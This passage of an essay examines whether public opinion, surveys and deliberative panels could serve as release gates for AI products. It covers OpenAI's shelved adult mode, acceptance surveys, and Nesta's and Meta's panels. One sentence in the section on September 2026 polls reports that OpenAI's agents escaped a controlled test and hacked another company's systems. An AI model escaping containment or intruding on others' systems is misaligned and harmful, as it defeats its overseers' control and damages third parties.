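- **Later in March.** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to the groups in its title.

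In early September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### The problem of checking ages

OpenAI's plan for a ChatGPT adult mode depended on telling adults from children. Its system estimates a user's age from behaviour, and in some regions the company may also ask for identification. OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide in January 2026, and some adults soon complained that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) calls the error rates unacceptable.

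A small error rate matters a great deal on a service this popular. If 20 million of a chatbot's users are under 18 and the system mistakes one in 20 of them for an adult, a million minors will have access to the erotica. The company could demand stronger evidence of adulthood, but then it would wrongly exclude more adults, the feature's intended customers.

OpenAI later used age detection for the opposite purpose. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it identified as under 18 into a stricter version of ChatGPT without romantic language. The system can be cautious here because an adult placed in the teenage version by mistake is only annoyed.

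### Which objections were about harm

Nearly all the reported objections from staff and advisers were about harm. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on concerns that the chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. One adviser warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed the feature, and OpenAI later dismissed her. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that the company cited a sex discrimination allegation, which she denies, and said that her opposition played no part.

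Access by minors is the strongest of these objections, since hardly anyone defends selling erotica to children. Dependence is harder to assess because refusing adults a product they asked for, for their own good, is paternalistic. The objection also rests partly on factual questions that nobody has settled. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

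Concern about offence affected OpenAI's decision mainly through its investors. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO* reports that they questioned risking the company's reputation for little commercial gain. Investors could think this without finding erotica distasteful themselves, if they expected customers or journalists to. Some employees may also have disliked the idea but preferred to talk about safety because that argument is more acceptable inside an AI company, though the reports don't show this.

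It is impossible to say which objection decided the matter. OpenAI was cutting other products that week, including its video app Sora, and explained the decision by saying it had more important work to do.

### Why companies react quickly to offence

An offensive product can embarrass its seller within a day, because a journalist can show readers the problem with a single picture or phrase. Customers may then leave, advertisers don't want their names beside the product, and payment companies can stop processing its payments. In August 2025, according to Sherman, 47 American state and territorial attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies to demand action against sexual images made without consent.

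This pressure makes private companies act quickly but unevenly. Some apps disappeared within hours of a journalist's question, while the EU took months to agree on its ban. The apps that disappear are often the ones a journalist has asked about. Business Today's *Apple takes down AI ‘nudify’ app* notes that Apple's reported removals that summer all came after Wired had contacted the company.

The stores also take up to 30 per cent of what the apps' users pay, and the Tech Transparency Project suspects that this has made them less vigilant. On its January figures, though, the two companies' combined share would be at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes, which is trivial for either of them. Sherman cites the watchdog's later estimate of $3.9 billion in combined revenue, but she counts Grok among the apps, so much of that money may have paid for ordinary chatbot use. The cost of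 properly testing hundreds of thousands of apps seems a likelier reason for the stores to be lax about small apps, though lost revenue is a more plausible motive for leaving a large one like Grok alone.

### Private taste and public power

The main defence of these rules is that they keep governments out of judging speech. In 2026 Minnesota passed a law against undressing tools, with a senate vote of 65 to 0. Elon Musk challenged it as an overbroad threat to free speech, and in October an appeals court put it on hold while the case continues. Apple can refuse the same tools without such a delay, because the First Amendment protects speech from governments, not companies.

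Private rules also don't stop developers from releasing a product elsewhere. Apple tells developers who dislike its guidelines that "there is always the open Internet", and a website can offer most of what an AI app does.

The objection is that two American companies set standards of taste for most of the world's phone users, who never voted for them. Their decisions also bind other AI companies. Apple's ban on pornography covers "explicit descriptions" of sexual activity meant to arouse, so OpenAI might have struggled to offer its erotica in the iPhone app even if it had solved the age problem.

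The arrangement doesn't reliably keep governments out either. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. Officials did not need a new law or a court order to get the app removed. Bonifield contrasts that quick removal with the stores' inaction over Grok and X.

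## What surveys show about the AI uses people reject

The public has no say in what Apple's reviewers find creepy or what worries OpenAI's investors. A government that wanted a more democratic gate could poll people about each product. The European Patent Office has ruled that polls are a poor guide to morality. But psychologists have since asked Americans about a hundred uses of AI, and the results give a fair idea of what such polls would measure.

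### One hundred uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, recruited 600 US residents through a paid research website and kept 589 after removing people who failed attention checks, rushed or looked like bots. The sample was representative of the US by sex, age and political affiliation. The study covered 100 uses, half of them personal, such as relying on AI for medical advice, and half organisational, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences. Twenty concerned how people treat AI itself.

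Each participant judged 12 uses drawn at random from one half of the list, so about 70 people judged each use. Participants first reported their experience with these uses. For each use, they then ticked any of five descriptions that applied: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. The researchers had chosen these five from 12 candidates after a pilot survey of 120 people, because they predicted best. Finally, participants rated how acceptable each use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

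The table shows ten of the uses, including the least and most accepted. The last five columns give the percentage of people who ticked each description.

| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 | 64 |
| Merging a pet with AI to make it more intelligent | 1.77 | 63 | 10 | 15 | 87 | 10 |
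| Letting AI set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91 | 20 | 39 | 50 | 62 |
| Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 | 12 |
| Flying passenger planes with no human pilot on board | 1.94 | 93 | 24 | 24 | 58 | 51 |
| Letting AI drive a car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 38 |
| Relying on AI to manage personal finances | 4.25 | 79 | 44 | 1 | 7 | 38 |
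| Using AI in drug discovery | 4.89 | 42 | 57 | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 | 29 | 39 | 17 | 38 | 24 |
| Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy | 6.01 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 19 | 1 |

Perceived risk alone poorly predicts which AI uses people find unacceptable. Participants rated romance with a robot about as unacceptable as an airliner without pilots, although fewer than half considered the romance risky. Nearly four in five thought letting AI manage personal finances was risky, but on average participants rated it slightly more acceptable than unacceptable.

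The list includes neither of the two products used throughout this comparison of gates, nudification tools and chatbots that help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Nudification is probably absent because the researchers removed uses that would be wrong with or without AI. The closest item to the chatbot is drug discovery, which is dual use, and people mostly accept it. They do object to forcing a personal AI to do things it was programmed to refuse (2.64), but that item concerns the user's wrongdoing, not the responsibility of the company that sold a system people can force.

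### What 91 per cent of the variation means

Eriksson and colleagues used the five descriptions to predict how acceptable people would find each use. They fitted a formula to 99 of the uses, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability. Predictions based on risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6 per cent.

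The researchers also fitted separate formulas for different kinds of use. The formula for organisational uses starts at 5.92 and adds the share of people who ticked each of five descriptions, multiplied by a weight: −1.64 for risky, +1.05 for beneficial, −2.27 for dishonest, −2.62 for unnatural and −0.99 for reducing accountability. For the nuclear launch decision, the formula gives about 1.34, close to the actual average of 1.31.

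In all three formulas, calling a use unnatural lowers its predicted score more than calling it risky. Suppose expert warnings about a biology chatbot raised the share of people who thought it risky from 10 to 90 per cent. The formula for personal uses subtracts 1.04 for risk, so the predicted score would fall by only about 0.8 points out of 7. The actual score would probably fall further, since people who heard the warnings would also see less benefit in the chatbot. But a gate built on this formula would react more strongly to a robot girlfriend than to the chatbot.

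The 91.4 per cent figure applies to ratings averaged over many people, which removes most individual disagreement. Only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses. A regulator could therefore predict fairly well how the public would rank a new use, but only after asking people whether it seemed risky, unnatural and so on. Predictions of a particular person's opinion would be much less accurate.

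The figure doesn't prove that the five qualities cause the verdicts either, because the same people ticked the descriptions and then rated acceptability. Someone who already dislikes robot romance may call it dishonest for that reason. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who accepted each use with those of people who rejected it, so that neither group's attitude could dominate the scores. The qualities then explained 46.6 per cent. This correction is probably too severe, because hardly anybody accepts the worst uses, yet those few people's ticks count for half the score. The true strength of the relationship probably lies between the two figures.

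The most serious limitation for release gates is that the "risky" tick box doesn't record how bad the outcome could be. The same share of participants, 94 per cent, ticked it for the driverless car and for AI control of nuclear launches, although a car crash may kill a few people and a nuclear war hundreds of millions. Participants gave the nuclear item a very low rating, which suggests they were well aware of this difference.

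### Objections that don't depend on the consequences

Some opponents of AI would keep their view even if the technology worked perfectly. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, reports four studies that surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed three signs of a moral conviction: benefits would not change their minds, they considered rare use as wrong as frequent use, and they thought the use was wrong everywhere.

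People who oppose an AI use regardless of its risks and benefits are a minority of the public. Their share depends on how many people oppose the use, since a majority of opponents is at least 22 per cent of the public when 44 per cent are opposed, but might be only 3 or 4 per cent when 6 per cent are. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use it studied.

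The convictions predict behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI benefited them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization, roughly the distance from the average person to someone in the top sixth, used AI 42 per cent less.

Risk estimates can't resolve this kind of objection because it isn't about risk. If a court showed that its sentencing software makes half as many mistakes as judges do, that should persuade someone who feared mistakes, but someone who thinks only a human being may send another to prison, whatever the error rate, would have no reason to change their mind.

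Moral and practical objections are easy to confuse. According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people with moral objections typically justified them in practical terms, so a regulator who fixed every practical defect they named might find them just as opposed as before. A practical objection can also be mistaken for a moral one. Someone who says that no benefit would change their mind about AI companions may not believe that companions could ever be good for people, and so may be rejecting the premise of the question.

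*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Agreement shows that a person objects morally, but not whether they would still object if the weapons killed fewer civilians. *Beyond Killer Robots* points out that testing objections that depend on outcomes requires questions that vary the expected performance, legality or civilian harm.

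*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants judged a sample of occupations with AI as it is now, then again while imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30 to 58 per cent. A separate scale measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits.

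*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, reports that about 12 per cent of the occupations surveyed remained off-limits because people found automating them repugnant. People did not want to automate roughly another 30 per cent even with better AI, but didn't find the idea repugnant enough to rule it out. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and athletes 5.52, while file clerks scored 2.17. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is too wide to be due to chance.

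The two research teams' findings probably differ because they asked about different uses of AI. One team asked about uses that provoke strong feelings, such as AI art and companions, and found that most opponents object on principle. Friis and Riley asked about 940 occupations, most of which few people feel strongly about, and found that most resistance disappears when AI improves. Their percentages are also shares of occupations, not people, so an occupation can move into the supported group while a committed minority still objects to automating it.

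Neither objections on principle nor judgements about performance would reliably stop the release of the biology chatbot. People who object on principle would keep AI out of jobs in the clergy and childcare, but AI doing a biostatistician's job scored only 2.54 for repugnance, so people apparently see little wrong with AI doing skilled work in that part of biology. Everyone else responds to claims about performance, which usually come from the company selling the product.

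### Dread and familiarity

From the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some hazards more than others by asking them to rate hazards such as nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles on many qualities. Two groups of qualities mattered most. The first was dread, which people felt towards hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The second was unfamiliarity, which covered hazards that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and ordinary people considered it much riskier than did experts, whose ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

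The AI surveys continue this approach by measuring what qualities people see in a use as well as how dangerous they think it is. Eriksson and colleagues report that in a German study by Brauner and colleagues, perceived risk and benefit almost fully explained how people valued 71 AI scenarios, and benefit mattered more. The American survey added three moral qualities because it covered human decisions to use AI, where people may also care about honesty or responsibility.

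Slovic's findings help explain why people easily overlook a chatbot's dangers. An engineered pandemic should score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity, but a chatbot scores low on both because millions of people use one every day and can close it whenever they like. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of a particular AI use tended to see it as less risky. Experience is good evidence about a chatbot's everyday faults, such as invented facts, but most users will never ask it about pathogens, so they learn nothing about that danger.

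### Polls on catastrophe in September 2026

Several American polls from September 2026 found widespread concern about catastrophic risk from AI. By then, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought it almost certainly would, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) are based on the combined total of 63 per cent, but only 37 per cent chose one of the two strongest answers.

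In the same poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Therefore, at least 15 per cent of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. Some may doubt that a pause would work. Others may have used "moderate risk" to express general unease, since few people would knowingly board a plane with a moderate risk of crashing.

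A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, asked about AI companies and policy. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23 per cent thought staying ahead was more important. Fifty-five per cent said slowing development would be good, and 13 per cent said it would be bad.

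These polls don't show how much the agent incidents changed people's minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. With samples of this size, a three-point difference could easily be chance. The hacking was also in the news alongside the warnings from Anthropic's staff and the companies' own calls for a slowdown, which 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed.

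Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The biology chatbot is an example of the first danger, which the public already fears.

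### Knowing which product is dangerous

All of these polls are about AI in general, but a release gate requires a decision about one product. A person can be very worried about AI-assisted terrorism without knowing which of five chatbots would help a terrorist.

*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) shows how hard it is for people to list specific dangers. In this small study, the researchers asked 40 Americans interested in technology to write emails to regulators, requesting that particular uses of facial recognition be banned or more widely adopted, and to explain the risks and benefits. Together, they came up with 22 realistic uses and 18 realistic risks, while a language model prompted by the researchers produced 138 uses.

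Participants were best at foreseeing effects on society, such as the loss of privacy. They barely mentioned technical failures, misuse or over-reliance, which the researchers say cause most recorded incidents. The study is too small to give precise rates. But its participants were more interested in technology than most people, and facial recognition is familiar from phones, so the general public would probably be worse at foreseeing problems with a hidden ability in a new model.

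People may also rely on their general attitude to AI when they judge a particular use. In *Particip-AI* (2024), a survey about possible future uses, 83 per cent of answers favoured developing the use described. Among those who opposed it, 54.9 per cent also thought that a general technology the survey called "Tech-X" should not exist, compared with 13.9 per cent of all participants. Similarly, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a single underlying attitude to AI explained participants' views better than separate concerns about each use. A poll about one chatbot may therefore partly measure attitudes to AI as a whole, which do not distinguish that chatbot from others on the market.

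Polls are more useful for deciding what kind of gate to have than for identifying dangerous models. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted independent safety standards, and most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said that federal officials should play a major role in setting them. Both results support leaving the identification of dangerous models to people who can test them, rather than to the public.

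### How repugnance changes

Even an accurate measure of what people find repugnant can go out of date. The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them, even when the objectors aren't measurably harmed. Many Christians once considered lending at interest sinful, but mortgages are now ordinary. Other transactions have become repugnant, most importantly buying and selling people, which was once legal in much of the world.

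In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, shows that a medical product can become acceptable. Before the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, critics called the method unnatural and feared that it would produce damaged children. It is now a routine treatment, and Robert Edwards, who helped develop it, received a Nobel prize in 2010. In the early 1970s, a gate based on whether the public found IVF abhorrent might well have stopped it, and the healthy children who did much to change people's minds would not have been born.

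The fear that IVF would produce damaged children was a prediction that evidence could refute. The complaint that IVF was unnatural faded without anybody refuting it, probably because people got used to IVF. Objections to some uses of AI may fade the same way. Eriksson and colleagues found that the uses people had the most experience with were also the most accepted, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.73 in the three groups of uses. They suggest that acceptance leads to use and use leads to more acceptance. But they surveyed people at only one point in time, so their results can't show how much of the correlation comes from experience and how much from people avoiding what they already dislike.

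Individual convictions seem to change more slowly. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people's moral scores predicted their use of AI up to 19 months later. A gate based on repugnance might therefore produce consistent decisions for a year or two but quite different ones after twenty years. Familiarity may also lead people to accept a product that is just as dangerous as before.

### How the question affects the answer

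*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults about AI that has feelings or experiences of its own. Forty-one per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31 per cent disagreed. Fewer supported a government ban, with 31 per cent in favour and 41 per cent opposed.

More people think nobody should build the system than disagree, but more people also oppose a ban than support one, so a campaigner and a company could each truthfully cite public opinion. These answers may be consistent, since a person can think something is wrong without wanting the law to forbid it, a view Hart would have recognised. A gate that legally refused the system because people think nobody should build it would still impose a ban that more people opposed than supported.

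Wording may also affect the answers. Dreksler and colleagues, who asked about "subjective experience", report that an earlier survey asking about "sentience" found majority support for a ban. Vague statements attract broad agreement. 85 per cent agreed that developers should begin implementing safeguards now against potential risks, but respondents weren't told what the risks were or who faced them. Not every change of format matters. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people for the probability of AI with subjective experience by a given year and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability, and the two groups' median forecasts did not differ significantly.

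The September polls also worded the question of slowing AI differently. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent supported a "pause", while 55 per cent of Reuters/Ipsos respondents called slowing down a good thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Different samples may explain part of the gap. Polls on banning superintelligence have the same problem, since a temporary pause and a permanent ban are very different policies.

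The order of questions can also bias answers. Friis and Riley asked about today's AI first and the improved version second, which may have signalled that they expected a change. Participants in Eriksson and colleagues' survey always ticked the moral descriptions before they rated acceptability, and someone who has just called a use risky, dishonest and unnatural might feel awkward calling it acceptable. Neither design shows how large the effect was. To measure it, a regulator would have to ask different groups the questions in different orders before relying on the answers to keep a product off the market.

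## Public panels that judge a specific AI tool

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, has tried a process called AI Social Readiness, which asks members of the public whether they would accept a named AI tool in UK public services, and on what conditions. Participants spend three and a half hours on the tool, whereas most survey respondents judge an AI use from a sentence or two and have nobody to ask about it. The process is a deliberative poll, which surveys a roughly representative group before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss it. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies.

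The process is a very weak release gate. It produces an advisory label that public-sector managers can ignore when deciding whether to buy or use a tool. It does not cover consumer products. Nesta says the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the project.

### How the process works

Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* and the reports on its first two trials describe the following steps.

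1. An independent AI expert reviews the tool against a standard list of risks, using information that the developer provides.
2. Nesta turns the review into short videos about the tool, its benefits, its risks and what the developer is doing about them. Nesta's staff, an AI expert and the developer check the scripts for accuracy and balance.
3. Groups of about eight people meet online or around a table with a facilitator. They learn about AI in general, then about the public service as it works now, and then about the tool. They hold nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes each.
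4. Participants answer polls individually throughout the session. They rate the same risks twice, first for AI in general and later for this tool. Near the end they choose up to three safeguards and say how they feel about public services using the tool.
5. Nesta combines the answers, looks for themes in the transcripts, and publishes a label and a longer report with recommendations.
6. The developer responds in the same report.

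The expert lists seven risks of the tool itself: unfair outcomes, inaccuracy, loss of privacy, decisions nobody can explain, decline over time, manipulation by outsiders and environmental harm. Participants also hear about five risks that depend on how an organisation uses AI, such as relying on it too heavily.

A label applies only to the tool in its current form. Nesta expects the developer to reassess the risks and seek public acceptance again after any significant change, such as removing the human check, letting the tool make recommendations about decisions, or altering the technology in a way that makes it less accurate or easier to manipulate. This is sensible, but it relies on the developer to notice and report the change. A developer that replaced the underlying AI model might be the only one to know that accuracy had fallen.

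### The trials of Consult and Magic Notes

The first tool, Consult, came from the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). It sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes, which officials then accept or change. The second, Magic Notes, came from the British company Beam. It records and transcribes a social worker's meeting, then drafts a summary for the social worker to correct.

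The table combines results from two 2025 Nesta publications, *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* and *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*

| | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | May and June 2025 | September and October 2025 |
| Participants | 144 people in 18 groups | 137 people in 18 groups, including 36 who receive social care |
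| Positive about public services using it | 60% | 83% |
| Expected it to benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Benefits outweigh the risks | 45% agreed, 29% disagreed | 74% agreed, 11% disagreed |
| Chose human oversight as a safeguard | 85% | 89% |
| Trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly | 34% before, 45% after | 46% before, 58% after |

(The Magic Notes ratings come from the 101 members of the general public, except for the trust figures, which also include the people receiving care.)

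Participants liked Consult mainly because it has a narrow task and people stay in charge of it. They doubted it would understand slang or sarcasm, and many groups disliked its dependence on a model from OpenAI, an American company. Nesta describes the 29 per cent as people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but they had only disagreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, so some may have thought the two were about equal.

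Participants worried most about manipulation. More than 75 per cent were still concerned after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it, and one said "it sounds like something they haven't got to grips with". The worry is reasonable, since a campaign group could write its responses to mislead the model. Their concern is also the best evidence from either trial that ordinary people can recognise a weak safeguard when someone shows them the problem.

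The most common worry about Magic Notes was inaccuracy, which concerned 47 per cent. Participants feared that the tool would mishear strong accents and that overworked social workers would stop checking its summaries. They wanted social workers to ask permission at every meeting and managers to do spot checks. Some thought that nobody should use the tool with victims of abuse. Councils typically delete the recordings after 30 to 60 days. Some participants found this reassuring, but several groups wanted councils to keep the recordings longer in case they were needed as evidence.

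Among people receiving care, 75 per cent felt positive about Magic Notes, compared with 83 per cent of the general public. Nesta found no statistically significant difference, but one group had only 36 people, so the gap would have had to be roughly twice as large to be significant. The groups differed more clearly in their discussions, where people receiving care talked more about mistakes in existing handwritten notes and asked why nobody had involved service users in testing the tool.

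Magic Notes may have done better partly because people were so unhappy with the service it was meant to improve. Only 13 per cent were satisfied with social care, and 27 per cent with government consultations. Participants also gave weight to pilot results in which 93 per cent of social workers valued the tool. But most of the information about Magic Notes came from self-reported surveys and interviews in the pilots and from testing by Beam's own engineers.

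### How the developers responded

In their published responses, neither developer named a change it had already made because of the panel. i.AI accepted the recommendations and said it was already testing alternatives to OpenAI's models. It promised a thorough exercise in which testers would try to manipulate Consult. Participants had asked what the tool would cost to run, and i.AI replied that analysing one recent consultation had cost less than £240 in model fees.

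Beam welcomed all the recommendations and said it was already working on many of them. It pointed to a new feature that warns social workers when a report leaves out a required topic, and said it was developing further training. It was also considering a website where people receiving care could read and review their notes. Both developers' plans may have led to improvements since then, but a plan that a developer already had is weak evidence that the panel influenced the developer.

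### What a panel adds to a poll

In November 2025 Nesta commissioned a national survey of 2,050 adults. Its *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 34 per cent opposed using AI in social care and 29 per cent supported it. A few weeks earlier, 83 per cent of the panel had felt positive about Magic Notes, but a minister who saw only the survey might have kept it out of social work.

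The panel judged a note-taking tool that a professional has to check, while survey respondents could have had any AI tool in mind, including software that decides who gets care. The gap may also be partly due to who took part. Nesta acknowledges that the Magic Notes participants started with relatively high trust in public bodies' use of AI, at 46 per cent. How unusual that was is unclear, because Nesta reports the national figure as 23 per cent in *Five essential insights* and 40 per cent in its press release.

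A panel can also attach conditions to its approval and give reasons for them. A council can act on the demand for spot checks, and a developer can test whether the doubt about sarcasm is justified. Nesta's questions are less useful for finding objections of principle. Its facilitators asked people what they liked, what they disliked and why, but the published prompts include no question about whether an objection would remain if the tool worked perfectly.

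A government could probably afford this process for any tool it planned to use nationally, which answers one of the European Patent Office's complaints about polls, that running one for every invention is hardly feasible. Nesta paid participants £70 to attend online or £90 in person. If half of the 144 people in the Consult trial attended each way, their fees came to about £11,500. The expert, the facilitators and the videos would add to that. The panels are also closer to Devlin's jury than anything at the patent office is, because participants discuss the matter before they decide, although they don't have to agree.

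### Problems with the trials

Participants see only the risks that the experts include. Nesta's list, for example, does not cover users who deliberately use the tool to harm someone else. That omission hardly matters for a program that summarises meetings, but it would matter a great deal for a chatbot. The developer supplies much of the evidence and reviews the scripts, which helps to catch factual errors but also gives it a chance to soften awkward passages. According to Nesta, the project's advisory group included people from i.AI and Beam.

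The samples were small and unevenly spread. With 144 people, chance can shift a result by about eight points in either direction, so the Consult trial can't show whether more of the public would be comfortable with the tool's risks (42 per cent) than uncomfortable (34 per cent). A quarter of the Consult participants lived in the North East of England, which has about 4 per cent of the UK's population, presumably because Nesta held sessions in Newcastle.

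Nesta's published methodology doesn't mention a control group of similar people who answered the same questions without watching the videos or joining the discussions. The rise in trust from 34 to 45 per cent may therefore have come from the information, or from an enjoyable afternoon of being listened to. Participants gave their second answers at the end of the same session, so the figures can't show whether the rise lasted. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an American deliberative poll from October 2025 that did use control groups.

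Neither tool has been refused, and it is not clear what would count as a refusal, because the label has no pass mark. Nesta concluded that the Consult ratings suggested "overall public satisfaction", but only 45 per cent of participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks, so Consult would have failed a rule requiring a majority. A government that wanted to use the panel as a gate would have to choose such a rule before the panel met. Otherwise, officials could pick whichever of the five ratings suited them.

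The Magic Notes panel also met late, when more than 100 councils were already piloting the tool, and several groups said the discussion should have come first. Rejecting the tool then would have meant taking a popular tool away from social workers, and few managers would do that on the advice of 137 people.

Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that runs the process, said in the press release that it could also build public confidence and help people "overcome initial concerns" about a tool. That is a legitimate aim for public services, but it is in some tension with judging whether those concerns are justified. The persistent worry about manipulation suggests that the sessions were not simply advertising.

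### Meta's community forums

Meta has run larger deliberative polls about AI with Stanford. In October 2023 it asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. They spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals in small groups and in sessions with experts (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). A control group of 1,108 other people answered both surveys but did not deliberate.

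American members of the control group became noticeably less willing to let an AI assistant give answers that some people might find offensive, although they had not taken part in any discussion. Without a control group, researchers could easily have attributed a similar change among the forum's participants to the forum itself.

Chang and colleagues compare the two groups' changes on 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 comparisons in total. Thirty showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but it had no measurable effect in about four out of five comparisons. The researchers argue that an unchanged opinion is still worth knowing, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it.

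The forum had little effect on attitudes to offensive output. Three of the proposals would have allowed chatbots to give answers that some people find offensive, and deliberation significantly changed opinions on only one of them, in one country. Brazilians became less willing to allow such answers from all chatbots, even where users know to expect them. Participants changed their minds more about memory. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, they turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user.

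Meta chose the countries and decides which topics suit a forum. It says a topic should affect a whole category of decisions, "not just a single product", so the forums are designed not to judge a named tool, unlike Nesta's panels. The 2023 questions covered topics such as privacy, human-like behaviour and romance with chatbots. None addressed whether Meta should release a chatbot at all, or what it should do if one could help with a cyberattack. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials for balance, but that does not make up for the omitted questions.

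The results did not bind Meta. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the forum informed its approach to chatbot memory, its notices to users and a more neutral default style for its AI agents. These claims are more specific than anything i.AI or Beam offered, but they come from Meta itself. Meta also had commercial reasons to give its chatbots a memory, so its decision to do so is weak evidence of how it would treat an unwelcome result.

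After a second AI forum in 2024, covering India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, Meta agreed to publish more about how it uses the results, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects, which Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine alongside Meta's in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*.

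### Could a panel judge a general-purpose model?

Both tools Nesta tested ran mainly on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The panels judged what Consult and Magic Notes did with the model and did not have to consider what else it could do. That was reasonable, because a tool that only summarises meetings gives a social worker little opportunity to use the model for something dangerous, such as asking about pathogens. But the trials are poor evidence of how a panel would judge GPT-4o itself, because participants approved of Consult largely for its limited task, and a general chatbot has no such limit.

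One way around this is to ask people about kinds of use. In November 2025, Stanford brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash for a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants in India and the United States favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

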